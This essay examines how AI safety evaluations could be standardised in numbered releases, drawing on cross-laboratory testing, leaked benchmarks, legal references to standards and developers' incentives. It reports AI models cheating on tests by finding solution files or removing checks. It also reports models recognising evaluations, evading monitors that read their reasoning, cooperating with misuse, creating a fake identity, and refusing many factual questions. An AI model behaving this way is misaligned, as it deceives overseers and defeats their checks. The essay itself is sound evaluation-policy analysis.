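Nobody seems to have proposed the full telecom or internet model for AI safety, with scheduled freezes, categories of change, trials by independent teams and sunset dates. Several proposals contain parts of it. *EIO-Agents* (2026), a specification for recording and checking evaluations of AI agents, comes closest in procedure. Any change to the specification's meaning requires a public proposal that lists what the change affects, at least 14 days of comment, a working implementation and a new numbered release. The specification's checking program must also catch 31 errors that the developers planted in a valid record. *EIO-Agents* requires only one implementation, whereas the IETF's top level requires two.

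The Linux Foundation (2026) launched the Appia Foundation in June 2026 to write open, modular specifications for assessing AI, with one layer for requirements and another for assessment. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the telecom company Ericsson are among the first members. The modules resemble the replaceable parts of Release 2, but the launch announcement includes no release schedule.

Drawing on 50 interviews with standards experts, Roberts and Ziosi conclude in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that ISO and similar bodies should write standards for "trailing-edge" matters, meaning well-established ones such as management processes. Quicker organisations, including industry consortia and AI safety institutes, would write the "leading-edge" technical specifications. In Release 2, ISO would then write some of the definitions, and other organisations would write nearly all of stage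 3. The trailing and leading edges correspond only roughly to the frozen and replaceable parts of a release, since a format for reporting dangerous-capability tests is new but still worth freezing for a year.

Experts disagree about how much of AI evaluation is ready to standardize. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) reports that NIST listed shared practices for testing and evaluating AI among the topics that were urgent and ready for standards, and methods for interpreting and explaining models among those that needed more science. Roberts and Ziosi think ISO is too slow to give detailed guidance on cutting-edge tests. Their interviews were about fairness in language models, where people disagree about the goal itself. They may be a little too pessimistic about cyber tests, because most people can agree on whether a model took over a network.

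Roberts and Ziosi only partly accept the internet precedent, in which newer bodies such as the IETF displaced ISO. Companies have less reason to cooperate on standards that limit harm to other people than on standards that let their products connect, unless outsiders pressure them.

Manheim and colleagues go further and argue that writing standards for AI audits one by one is harmful, because the standards multiply, conflict and go out of date with nobody responsible for retiring them. They want a permanent board instead, like the one that sets accounting rules in the United States. The committee behind Release 2 is a board of this kind, but it would probably not satisfy them. They prefer principles to requirements that keep changing, with auditors interpreting the principles and the board giving guidance on new cases. They also want auditors to examine a company's management and safety culture,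 which a cyber test does not cover.

Acting on two of their warnings would improve the design. A fixed limit tends to become a target, so a developer might train a model until it just fails the last step of the takeover. The report should record how far the model got in each attempt. Developers can also treat an audit as a round of debugging, quietly fixing whatever the auditors find. Under Release 2, a developer that fails, retrains the model and passes would also have to report the failure.

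Recording partial progress also fits the proposal in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) that standards bodies agree on a list of "precursory capabilities", the skills without which a model could not carry out a given harmful task. For a network takeover, these might include finding a way in, gaining administrator rights and moving from one computer to another. A model that had mastered all but one would be a warning months before any model crossed the threshold. But a model may find a route that skips a step the experts thought necessary, so a missing skill should not count as proof of safety.

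### Would a release fix immature science in place?

People understand AI capabilities poorly and new ones appear quickly, so an early standard would be incomplete and partly wrong. Once it existed, companies would buy tools and train staff to meet it, which would make better methods harder to introduce. Pistillo raises this objection against the list of precursory capabilities, and it applies to the whole of Release 2.

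The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes how the government institutes that test AI models refocused their work on strengthening the science behind evaluations. Nobody has a settled way to adjust a score when a model suspects it is being tested. When the evaluator Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform, the model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it recognised an alignment test. Even basic definitions can be wrong. Manheim and colleagues recall that people assumed text-only models could not carry out projects with several stages, until programs such as AutoGPT chained them together in early 2023. A standard frozen in 2022 might have defined the thing under test as a model that answers one question at a time.

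Pistillo replies that experts can start with what they already agree on, even if it is only part of the list. A small consortium could settle a first version quickly and a formal body could adopt it later, as happened with SERT, a tool for rating the energy efficiency of computer servers. Numbered releases strengthen this reply because a mistaken definition in Release 2 would last about a year before its sunset date, rather than the usual five years between ISO revisions. Task sets would not lock anything in, because the committee could replace them at any time. It might need to do so almost immediately, since METR called its enlarged task set nearly saturated a month after introducing it.

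The reply is convincing for the report format, since reports that give the same details make it easier for researchers to find out which methods work, but it is weaker for thresholds. Someone has to guess that a model becomes too dangerous to release without more safeguards once it can take over one simulated network, and putting that guess in a standard would give it more authority than the evidence supports. A careful committee could mark the threshold as provisional in the first release, so that developers had to report their results against it but crossing it had no automatic consequences. Developers would meanwhile keep using their own thresholds, which rest on the same immature science.

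## Can safety tests be checked the way two phones are checked against each other?

When engineers connect two phones, they can tell whether the call goes through. A safety test has no equally clear outcome. A model may pass because it is safe, because the laboratory tested it badly, or because it behaves differently in the test than it does once customers use it.

The closest AI counterpart to the IETF's two independent implementations is two laboratories testing the same model from the same written instructions and comparing their results. Government institutes have been trying this since 2024.

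### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The exercise was for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that the tests were public and probably saturated, but that this hardly mattered because the institutes wanted to compare their methods.

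One of the tests, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems with a single correct answer, so it is about as close as AI testing gets to checking two phones against each other. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The US and Singapore institutes used the same eight examples, but their scores were 6.5 percentage points apart.

| Institute | GSM8K (maths) | SQuAD2.0 (reading) |
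|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 |

The teams exchanged code, read the model's answers together and found two mundane causes. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and the teams had set different limits on how much the model could write while reasoning. After they fixed both, the largest gap was 1.6 points.

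This comparison worked much like two companies testing their phones together. An instruction to "report the model's accuracy" leaves both choices open, and the mismatch showed what a better instruction would have to specify. But the teams looked for errors because their scores differed. If all three had used the same faulty program, their scores would have matched and they might never have looked.

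On SQuAD2.0, which includes questions that the text does not answer, the gap had a different cause. The US team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams used basic instructions. Debugging could not remove this gap because the teams had measured the model under different conditions. A standard has to specify whether laboratories should measure what a model does with basic instructions or what it can do with help before a difference between their results can be informative.

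### Scoring an agent

The network's third exercise moved from testing models with questions to testing them as agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages, covering fraud and leaks of private information. Two models carried out the tasks with simulated tools. Human annotators and two other models judged what they did.

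In one kind of task, a user asks the agent to post some tweets from a file, one of which contains a password. The agent can pass by leaving the password out or by asking the user what to do. The first judge model disagreed with the humans in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the second in 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans. If an agent started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question, the humans failed it for partly complying, but some judges passed it because it had not finished the request.

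The human annotators also sometimes disagreed with each other, for example on whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the person's name. A phone specification defines a correct reply before anyone tests a phone, but these annotators were still refining their definitions during the exercise. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on how to judge ambiguous cases, which fits the earlier suggestion that a release should freeze its definitions.

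In a separate part of the exercise, institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models on two public hacking benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode, and varied one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark mattered most, while changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect. This is slightly reassuring about small differences between laboratories, but the institutes tested only two models, both fairly weak. Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens also made almost no difference, but in the AISI test that OpenAI cites, performance was still rising at 100 million tokens. A setting that has little effect on one generation of models may therefore have a large effect on the next.

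Luck also produces disagreement, as it did in the invented trial of Release 2. On 49% of the Intercode tasks, one model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. The other model did so on 57%. In this exercise, the uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

Faults in the test computers, such as missing files, contributed to some of the failures. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the models ran into such faults on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. A stronger model might have found a way around them. A second laboratory that copied the set-up would have copied the faults too, so its matching score would have seemed to confirm the first result.

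### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, with some outer safeguards relaxed. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that the simulated scenarios covered misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). None of the models appeared seriously misaligned. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more often cooperated with misuse, for instance by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

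Anthropic and OpenAI used different tests, unlike the three laboratories in the 2024 pilot, which all ran the same ones. The exercise could therefore show whether two different methods led to the same conclusion, but not whether either method was repeatable. The conclusions did agree to some extent. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both companies found reasoning models better than general chat models such as GPT-4.1 at resisting jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety training). A mistake in one company's scenarios would be unlikely to produce the same pattern in the other's results.

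Testing by a competitor also helps because a developer can't easily tune a model to tests it has never seen. Anthropic's report is more believable because it concluded that o3 was at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models. But each company knew its own models much better and could probably get more out of them, so OpenAI warned against exact comparisons.

The companies' results also depended on how they valued a refusal. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more but also got more wrong. Running the test again would not let a laboratory decide which company did better, because that depends on whether an unhelpful answer is worse than a false one.

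### AILuminate's public and hidden prompts

AILuminate comes closer to a versioned standard. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, uses it to test how chat systems respond to prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and weapons. Version 1.0 has more than 24,000 prompts per language, 12,000 public and 12,000 private. Specially trained models decide which responses are unacceptable, and the chat system receives a grade such as "Good" or "Very Good".

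A developer can practise before the official test, much as a phone maker tests a prototype before sending it for certification. But as MLCommons' *Technical Users* explains, the developer may use practice results only internally. Only results from the official test, which uses secret prompts and a private evaluator, may appear under the MLCommons name. This prevents a company from practising until it gets a good score and then advertising that score.

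The version number matters because the grades are relative. In version 1.0, "Good" means a system gave roughly as many unacceptable responses as a reference built from small open models. If a later version used a better reference, an unchanged system could get a lower grade.

AILuminate covers only part of what a frontier safety standard would need. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* says that version 1.1 tests single exchanges and leaves out hazards that need a longer conversation. It would not detect a model that gives a harmful answer after ten harmless-looking questions, or an agent that breaks into a network. Companies can also keep their models out of the results. A page of French results from MLCommons lists models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA under "Opt Out" because their providers had prohibited benchmarking or asked for their results to be omitted.

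### When the answers leak

Phone testers publish their conformance tests, and manufacturers build phones to pass them. This does little harm, because a phone that replies correctly to every test message does most of what the network needs. But an AI model that has seen the questions in a safety test may have learned only the answers.

Consider a model that can solve 60% of a certain kind of problem, and suppose that 30% of the test's questions were in its training data with their answers. It would score

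0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%.

A second or third laboratory would also get 72%, so repeating the test would make the wrong number look more certain. In a test of safeguards, leakage can make a model look safer than it is, because a developer can train the model to refuse the leaked prompts while slightly different ones still work.

Hidden prompts help to detect whether a developer has trained a system on the public ones. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as AILuminate needed, and MLCommons divided them into a public practice test and a hidden official one. The two tests should therefore be about equally difficult. Suppose the same evaluator found 90 unacceptable responses to the 12,000 public prompts and 180 to the 12,000 hidden ones. Luck would seldom produce a gap above about 35, so the developer had probably trained on the public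 prompts or very similar ones.

Models can also obtain answers during the test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the NAAIMES network's guidance for evaluators, describes models that searched for the answers online, found a solution file left in the test environment, or removed the checks they were failing. If two laboratories leave the same loophole open, both will count the cheating as success unless someone reads the transcripts.

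### Which model did the laboratory test?

A safety test result applies to one configuration of a model, and configurations with the same name can behave very differently. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, assessed GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several variants that shared one trained model but had different safeguards. Some safeguards were separate programs that screened for dangerous biology, and others were part of the model's own behaviour.

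With the separate programs switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. Three laboratories could therefore have tested "GPT-6.2 Astra" that autumn and correctly reached different conclusions. The early result was still worth publishing because it showed that the protection had depended on the separate programs for a while.

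Laboratories using identical configurations can still score refusals differently. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI counts refusals as successes when estimating the model's biological capabilities, because a model that refuses might have known the answer. This gives a cautious upper bound. A laboratory that counted refusals as failures would report lower capabilities from the same transcripts. The commentary suggests that a few of the card's large capability increases may have come from this adjustment.

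NAAIMES offers a sensible rule for such cases, which is that evaluators should always score answers the same way. As in Release 2, the purpose of the test still decides whether every model gets the same set-up.

Elicitation can also go too far, because a team that keeps adjusting its prompts to one set of questions will end up with prompts that work unusually well on those questions. NAAIMES therefore suggests reserving perhaps 20% to 30% of the questions for the final run. A second laboratory would also be a good check if it developed its own prompts before comparing them with the first team's.

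### Models that recognise a test

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in autumn 2025, often recognised that it was being tested. Nolan's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) quotes it telling researchers that it would prefer everyone to be "honest about what's happening". The problem has since grown. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reported more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knew when it was under evaluation. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

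These two findings are worse together, because reading a model's reasoning is the usual way to notice that it has recognised a test. NAAIMES warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that researchers are still working out how to measure this.

The car industry had a similar problem when Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Any number of laboratories could have run the same test and agreed that the cars were clean. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by measuring the exhaust on the road. An AI model could learn to behave differently during tests without any engineer planning it, since much of its work in training is scored.

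If an agent detects that it is being tested, the results can make it look safer or more dangerous than it is. In the network's third exercise, one agent applied for a US Social Security number with a fake identity it had created, while describing the task as a simulation. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven cases in English in which an agent seemed to detect that its environment was not real. Such an agent might have refused the same request from a real criminal, so the test could have overstated the danger.

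The obvious remedy is to make tests more like ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast the model's misbehaviour by simulating deployment with traffic from the company's own use of Codex, its coding agent. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* describes a follow-up to the third exercise that was smaller but used more realistic tasks, tools and environments.

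More realistic tests are also harder to compare. Identical set-ups make results easy to compare across laboratories, but they also give the model the same clues that it is being tested. A committee could ask one laboratory to repeat the test exactly and another to change the names, layout and wording while keeping the difficulty the same. If the exact repeat matched the original result and the altered version did not, something other than the ability being tested was affecting the score.

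### Tests that nobody should publish

A laboratory needs the full text of a phone test to repeat it, but publishing the full text of some AI tests would be dangerous. Good questions about making a pathogen may reveal which steps are difficult, and the transcripts may contain correct answers. Anyone who reads how a successful attack on a model's safeguards worked can also use it.

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's AI safety institute, recommends disclosing a test's purpose, method, configuration and uncertainty, while withholding details that would enable misuse or spoil the test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three tiers for information about biological tests, one for the public, one for trusted experts and one that stays private. Information would be shared with a wider group only when there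 is high confidence that doing so would cause no harm.

These precautions seem right, but they leave few laboratories able to repeat the most important tests. Experts in a small, trusted group will often have trained together and used the same tools, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers.

Evaluators may also need to hide their questions from the developer. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer could keep the questions and train on them. But the developer has good reasons not to give the model's weights to an outsider. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods don't protect either side adequately, especially evaluators. Contracts can forbid the developer to keep the questions, though an evaluator may find it hard to check whether the developer has complied.

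Two laboratories with a secret task set could easily let outsiders confirm that both had used the same questions. Each would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the set, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Outsiders could compare the codes without seeing any of the questions, but they would still have to trust the laboratories about whether the questions were any good.

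### Repeatable but not necessarily valid

A method is repeatable if other people who follow it get about the same result. It is valid if the result measures what it is supposed to measure and still holds outside the laboratory. The EU's Code of Practice treats these as separate requirements. As NAAIMES points out, developers must show that their evaluations are reproducible and also that they have internal and external validity.

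Leaked questions, models recognising that they are being tested, and faults shared across laboratories all make a test less valid without making its results less repeatable. Comparing laboratories is still worthwhile, because a method that fails the comparison isn't ready for a standard. If two careful teams follow the same written method and one reports 40% while the other reports 70%, a committee cannot sensibly set a threshold at 50%. The 2024 pilot found this kind of problem in a maths test, which is easy to score. A test of whether an agent can take over a network leaves testers many more choices.

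OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* argues that a shared technical language would let national and international institutions trust each other's work. With repeatable tests, an institute in one country could then accept a result from another without spending weeks repeating it, though it should know which claims a repeated result can support.

| Claim | Can repeated testing support it? | What else is needed |
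|---|---|---|
| Other evaluators can follow the instructions | Yes | Teams that did not write them |
| This configuration solves about 40% of these tasks | Yes | Several attempts at each task, and checks for cheating |
| The model can carry out this attack | Yes | Somebody to read the successful run |
| Model A is more capable than model B | Partly | Equal effort on both, and questions neither has seen |
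| The model cannot carry out this attack | Only for the effort the testers made | Reasons to think more effort would not change the result |
| The safeguards will hold after release | Only against the attacks the testers tried | Continued attempts to break them |
| The model will behave the same way in ordinary use | No | Realistic tests, and monitoring after release |

The results in the table can confirm danger more readily than safety, much as a lower bound in Release 2 could show that a model was dangerous but not that it was safe. If one laboratory reports a success, a second can rule out a mistake with fairly little work. A standard could therefore let a confirmed success trigger stronger safeguards automatically, but it should not let two clean reports remove them.

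Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI clarified in the change log that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. If two laboratories each complete 1,000 independent runs and see no failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.15% (3/2,000). At that rate, a model that carries out a million tasks a day could still fail at 1,500 of them. Even this limit applies only if the tests resemble the tasks and the model behaves the same way in both.

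## Can a law refer to a standard that keeps changing?

In August, the invented committee corrected its scoring program, which turned Release 2.0 into Release 2.1. If a law had required developers to pass the test in "Release 2.0", they would have had to keep using the faulty program until somebody amended the law.

A dated reference names one edition of a standard and excludes all later ones. An undated reference names only the standard, so it means whichever edition is current when someone applies the law. With an undated reference, legislators don't have to amend the law for each new edition, but the people who write the standard can change what the law requires.

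3GPP's undated references to its own specifications fall in between, since they include later corrections to the same release but no new functions. A law could likewise cite "Release 2, as corrected". That would have covered the August correction, but legislators would be trusting a private committee to decide what counts as a correction.

### Why US rules name an edition

US federal agencies often make a private standard compulsory by citing it in a rule, a practice called incorporation by reference. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), incorporation covers only the edition the Director of the Federal Register has approved, not later amendments, so an agency could not cite a standard "as corrected". According to the eCFR, the government's online version of the code, the agency must also give the standard's title, date and edition, and state where people can get a copy.

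These requirements give people notice of exactly which text binds them. They also make the agency accountable, because it has to choose the edition, usually after public comment, and a court can review its reasons.

The third reason for naming an edition is constitutional. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it allowed an agency to rely on a private company's work because the agency kept the final decision. A committee on which AI developers write rules for their competitors looks uncomfortably like the arrangement in *Carter*, so an agency would be wise to approve each release itself.

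Updating a rule to cite a newer standard is slow. The Director's approval takes at most 20 working days once the agency has met the requirements, according to eCFR's *When will the Director approve a publication?* Amending the rule takes much longer, because the agency normally has to publish a proposal, collect comments and answer them, and it may have more urgent work. In February 2022, the workplace safety agency, OSHA, proposed an update to its forklift design rules, which still cited a standard from 1969.

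OSHA softens the effect by not penalising employers who follow a newer edition that protects workers at least as well. An AI regulator could copy this policy, but it would be harder to apply because a new task set may be more difficult in some respects and easier in others. Someone would have to decide whether passing it was at least as good as passing the old one.

### Europe's Official Journal

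Since 1985, EU product laws have often contained only the essential requirements and left the technical details to private standards bodies, as *The harmonized standards before the ECJ* explains. A company that follows a harmonised standard gains a legal "presumption of conformity", but only once the European Commission has published a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A company can use a newer edition before its reference is published, but it must then show for itself that it complies with the law.

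The Commission's check can catch weaknesses. In January 2025 it published references to three cybersecurity standards for internet-connected radio equipment, such as phones, but withheld the presumption of conformity for products whose users could choose not to set a password. Manufacturers then had only six months before the requirements applied, and the Commission had already postponed them by a year because the standards were late.

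### When a standard becomes part of the law

The Commission has good reason to be careful, because the EU's highest court treats harmonised standards as part of EU law. In the first case, James Elliott Construction had bought crushed stone from Irish Asphalt for a building in Dublin. The contract required the stone to meet an Irish standard based on a European one (RENFORCE Blog, 2017). The stone did not meet it, and the building suffered massive damage. The Irish Supreme Court asked the European court whether it could interpret a text that a private body had written.

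In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that it could rule on what a harmonised standard means. National law still governed the contract itself, as EU Law Radar notes. If an AI standard required "suitable memory tools", as the first draft of Release 2 did, a court might eventually have to decide which tools were suitable.

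The decision also raised the question of who may write such a text. Medzmariashvili's *Opening the ECJ's Door to Harmonised European Standards?* also discusses whether the EU may lawfully delegate rule-making to private standards bodies at all. In *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction*, Van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin (2017) expected the court to assess the legality of standards more actively, and reported that the European Parliament also wanted more control and accountability. The Commission afterwards examined standards more closely before publishing their references, and industry groups complained about the backlog.

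Lawyers have disputed how far the ruling goes. *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) argues that the ruling concerns only the court's power to answer questions from national courts. That reading became harder to defend after a second case, which did not involve such questions.

In 2018 two campaign groups asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, on toys and chemicals. The Commission refused because the standards bodies claimed copyright, according to Verfassungsblog (2024), and a lower court upheld the refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union overturned that decision in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024). It held that the standards were part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public interest in reading the law outweighed the standards bodies' commercial interests. The court did not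 abolish copyright in standards, but LexisNexis' *Overriding public interest requires disclosure of EU harmonised standards* (2024) concludes that its reasoning applies to other harmonised standards.

This is awkward for AI safety, where evaluators have to keep their questions secret. If Task Set B were part of a harmonised standard, anyone could ask the Commission for a copy. The Commission could refuse on grounds of public security, which might work for questions about pathogens but probably not for most others. Even then, it might be unable to enforce an unpublished text. In 2005, security staff at Vienna airport took Gottfried Heinrich off a plane for carrying tennis rackets in his hand luggage. The EU had put its list of banned articles in an unpublished annex, and in 2009 the court held that the annex could not bind passengers.

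A better solution is probably to put the harm, the threshold and the test method in the published standard but leave out the questions, as with a school exam that has a public syllabus. Evaluators could then replace Task Set A with Task Set B without changing the legal text. Developers would need some way to challenge an unfair question, perhaps before an independent expert who could read the secret questions.

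### What AI laws let officials change

Legislators in California and the EU have tried several ways of keeping AI rules current without passing a new law each time.

| Provision | What can change without a new law | Who decides | Check on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, developers' frameworks | Thresholds, tests and safeguards | Each developer | Published reasons |
| California, definitions of who must comply | Nothing | The Legislature, after yearly advice | An ordinary vote |
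| EU AI Act, compute threshold | The number | The Commission | Parliament or the member states can object |
| EU Code of Practice | The recommended measures | Independent experts, with the AI Office | The AI Office assesses whether the code is adequate |

California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect in January 2026 and mostly avoids citing standards. Under the State of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, each large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe how it incorporates national and international standards and accepted best practice. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a "material modification", publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

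This has the flexibility of an undated reference without giving a committee any power, since developers decide what to adopt. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports starting with required transparency because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Trust but Verify* (2026) adds that the disclosures should give governments evidence for later rules. Both arguments are reasonable, but a developer can weaken its framework, publish a justification and still comply. It also has some say over when it must publish one, because SB 53 does not define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025).

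SB 53's own definitions are harder to change. A "frontier model" is one that a developer trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a "large" frontier developer has annual revenue above $500 million. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year from 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can adopt them. The California Legislature's earlier *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed, would have let an agency update the definition of a covered model by regulation. A draft of SB 53 gave the Attorney General similar power over the definition of a large developer, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

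The delay matters because a developer can already train a capable model with fewer than 10^26 operations, as Anthropic says it did for most of its 2026 Claude models. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page gives 1 June 2026 as the deadline for public input on the definitions. If legislators pass an ordinary bill in 2027, it will take effect on 1 January 2028, 19 months after that deadline. At Epoch AI's estimated rate, the compute needed for a given capability will fall by a factor of 6^(19/12), or about 17, in those 19 months. A bill passed by a two-thirds vote can take effect immediately.

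The yearly review also missed the first definition to cause trouble, that of a "critical safety incident". SB 53 requires developers to report these incidents, but the definition covers loss of control mainly where someone dies or is injured, so an agent that hacks another company might not count. In September 2026, less than nine months after the law took effect, the governor used the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) to request advice on adding a range of loss-of-control incidents. A scheduled review should therefore cover every definition, or at least let officials add definitions to its list.

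In November the state's advisers recommended that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If legislators agree, they will have to choose between dated and undated references, a choice SB 53 has mostly let them avoid.

The EU's AI Act gives officials more discretion. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The Commission can change that number by a delegated act, a measure that adjusts non-essential parts of a law within limits the legislators have set. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. By comparison, the AI Act itself took more than three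 years to pass. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users.

Officials in both places must still decide what the number is for, because a yearly review can't settle that from data alone. If the number is meant to identify the frontier, it should rise as developers use more compute, but if it is meant to catch a fixed level of danger, it should fall as algorithms improve.

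The AI Act relies on a code of practice for the detailed measures, and the code can be revised without amending the Act. Developers can use the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, and those who don't sign it must show that they comply in another way. Following the code does not give developers the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would. This seems a fair exchange, since developers get less legal certainty but experts can revise the code more easily.

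### A model approved under the old release

Suppose a developer tests a model under Release 1 in May and a regulator approves it that month. Release 2 takes effect in July, and new reports can't use Release 1 after December. The following March, thousands of companies are still using the model. Legislators or regulators need to decide by then whether the May approval still counts.

A law could exempt a model from later versions of the standard for as long as it stays in use, since its developer followed the rules of the time and customers have built products around it. But better tools can make a model more dangerous even if its weights don't change, as happened when a better harness improved GPT-5.5's results on long cyber tasks. An exemption also gives developers a reason to rush models out before a stricter version of the standard takes effect. Putting an expiry date on the exemption would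 limit both problems.

A deadline for retesting removes the permanent advantage, but dangerous models may stay in use until it arrives. The AI Act gives developers until 2 August 2027 to bring general-purpose models released before August 2025 into line with its rules. Developers can retire many of those models before then, so for those models the deadline works much like an exemption. A short deadline would create a queue. If 30 older models need retesting and two laboratories can each test one model every two weeks, the work will take 30 weeks. Some developers would withdraw an old model rather than pay for the test, and its customers would have to switch to another model quickly.

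The third possibility is to require a new test only after a material change. The AI Act does this for most high-risk systems already on the market when its rules for them begin to apply. This approach saves laboratories from repeating tests on models that haven't changed, but developers can avoid a test by dividing a large update into small ones. Suppose a retest is due when an update raises a model's capability score by 10%. Six updates of 8% each would raise the score by 59% without triggering a test. Regulators should measure change from the last full test, and count new tools and internet access as well as changes to the weights. They should also let developers release urgent safety fixes without waiting for a test, since developers may otherwise delay them.

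Material change is still a poor trigger when the threat comes from outside. If attackers find a way past the model's misuse filter, the May approval no longer means much, even though the developer has changed nothing.

A combination would probably work best. Regulators could require developers to try newly discovered attacks on all their deployed models within weeks, since this doesn't require a full retest. For capability retests, they could set earlier deadlines for the models that came closest to the threshold under Release 1. A material change to a model would bring its deadline forward. If a model fails, its developer would have to strengthen its safeguards or withdraw it.

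Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw the model, and users can remove many of the safeguards. A retest can still warn network defenders about what an attacker could do with the model. But regulators can't rely on a later release of the standard to correct an approval that was too generous, so they should demand a larger margin of safety before a developer publishes the weights.

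## Who would run the cycle, and why would developers keep to it?

The big phone makers all eventually adopt 3GPP's latest release, though hardly any law requires them to. AI developers have much weaker reasons to keep up with a safety standard, and they might ignore one even if its committee copied 3GPP's freezes, change requests and version numbers exactly.

### Why phone makers keep up

A phone that departs from the specification may not connect, and its buyer will then return it. Many operators also refuse uncertified phones. The penalty comes quickly and falls on the company that made the mistake, and no regulator has to investigate.

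Companies can also earn money by taking part. If a 3GPP specification requires a patented technique, the patent's owner can charge a royalty on every phone that uses it, though it has to offer licences on fair and reasonable terms. Qualcomm's licensing business brings in more than $5 billion a year, much of it from patents of this kind. Royalties tempt companies to push for features mainly because they own the patents. But they also give companies a reason to send good engineers to the meetings and to want the next release, which usually brings something new to sell. Nobody collects royalties on testing whether an AI model can help make biological weapons, and a new release of a safety standard would mostly bring developers new costs.

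Phone makers can be just as careless when these rewards are missing. For example, they left the cipher GEA-1 in phones after it was banned, and those phones could still connect to networks and be certified.

### When ignoring a standard costs nothing

An AI model works just as well if its developer ignores a safety standard, and it may reach customers sooner. That matters when the leading developers release new models every two or three months, because six weeks of testing and repairs could take up half the time a model spends ahead of its competitors.

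Suppose that following the standard costs a developer c in lost sales and lowers the chance of a disaster by p. The disaster would do harm worth H, and the developer would bear a share s of it through lawsuits and lost customers. If only money matters, the developer will comply when

s × p × H > c,

but society as a whole gains whenever p × H > c. Take some invented figures: c is $50 million, p is 0.1% and H is $100 billion. The standard then prevents $100 million of expected harm, twice what it costs. But a developer that bears a tenth of the harm saves only $10 million by complying, so it ends up $40 million worse off.

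When a phone can't connect, the manufacturer bears most of the loss, so s is close to 1. A regulator who caught half of all violations would have to fine the AI developer in this example more than $80 million to make up the difference. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

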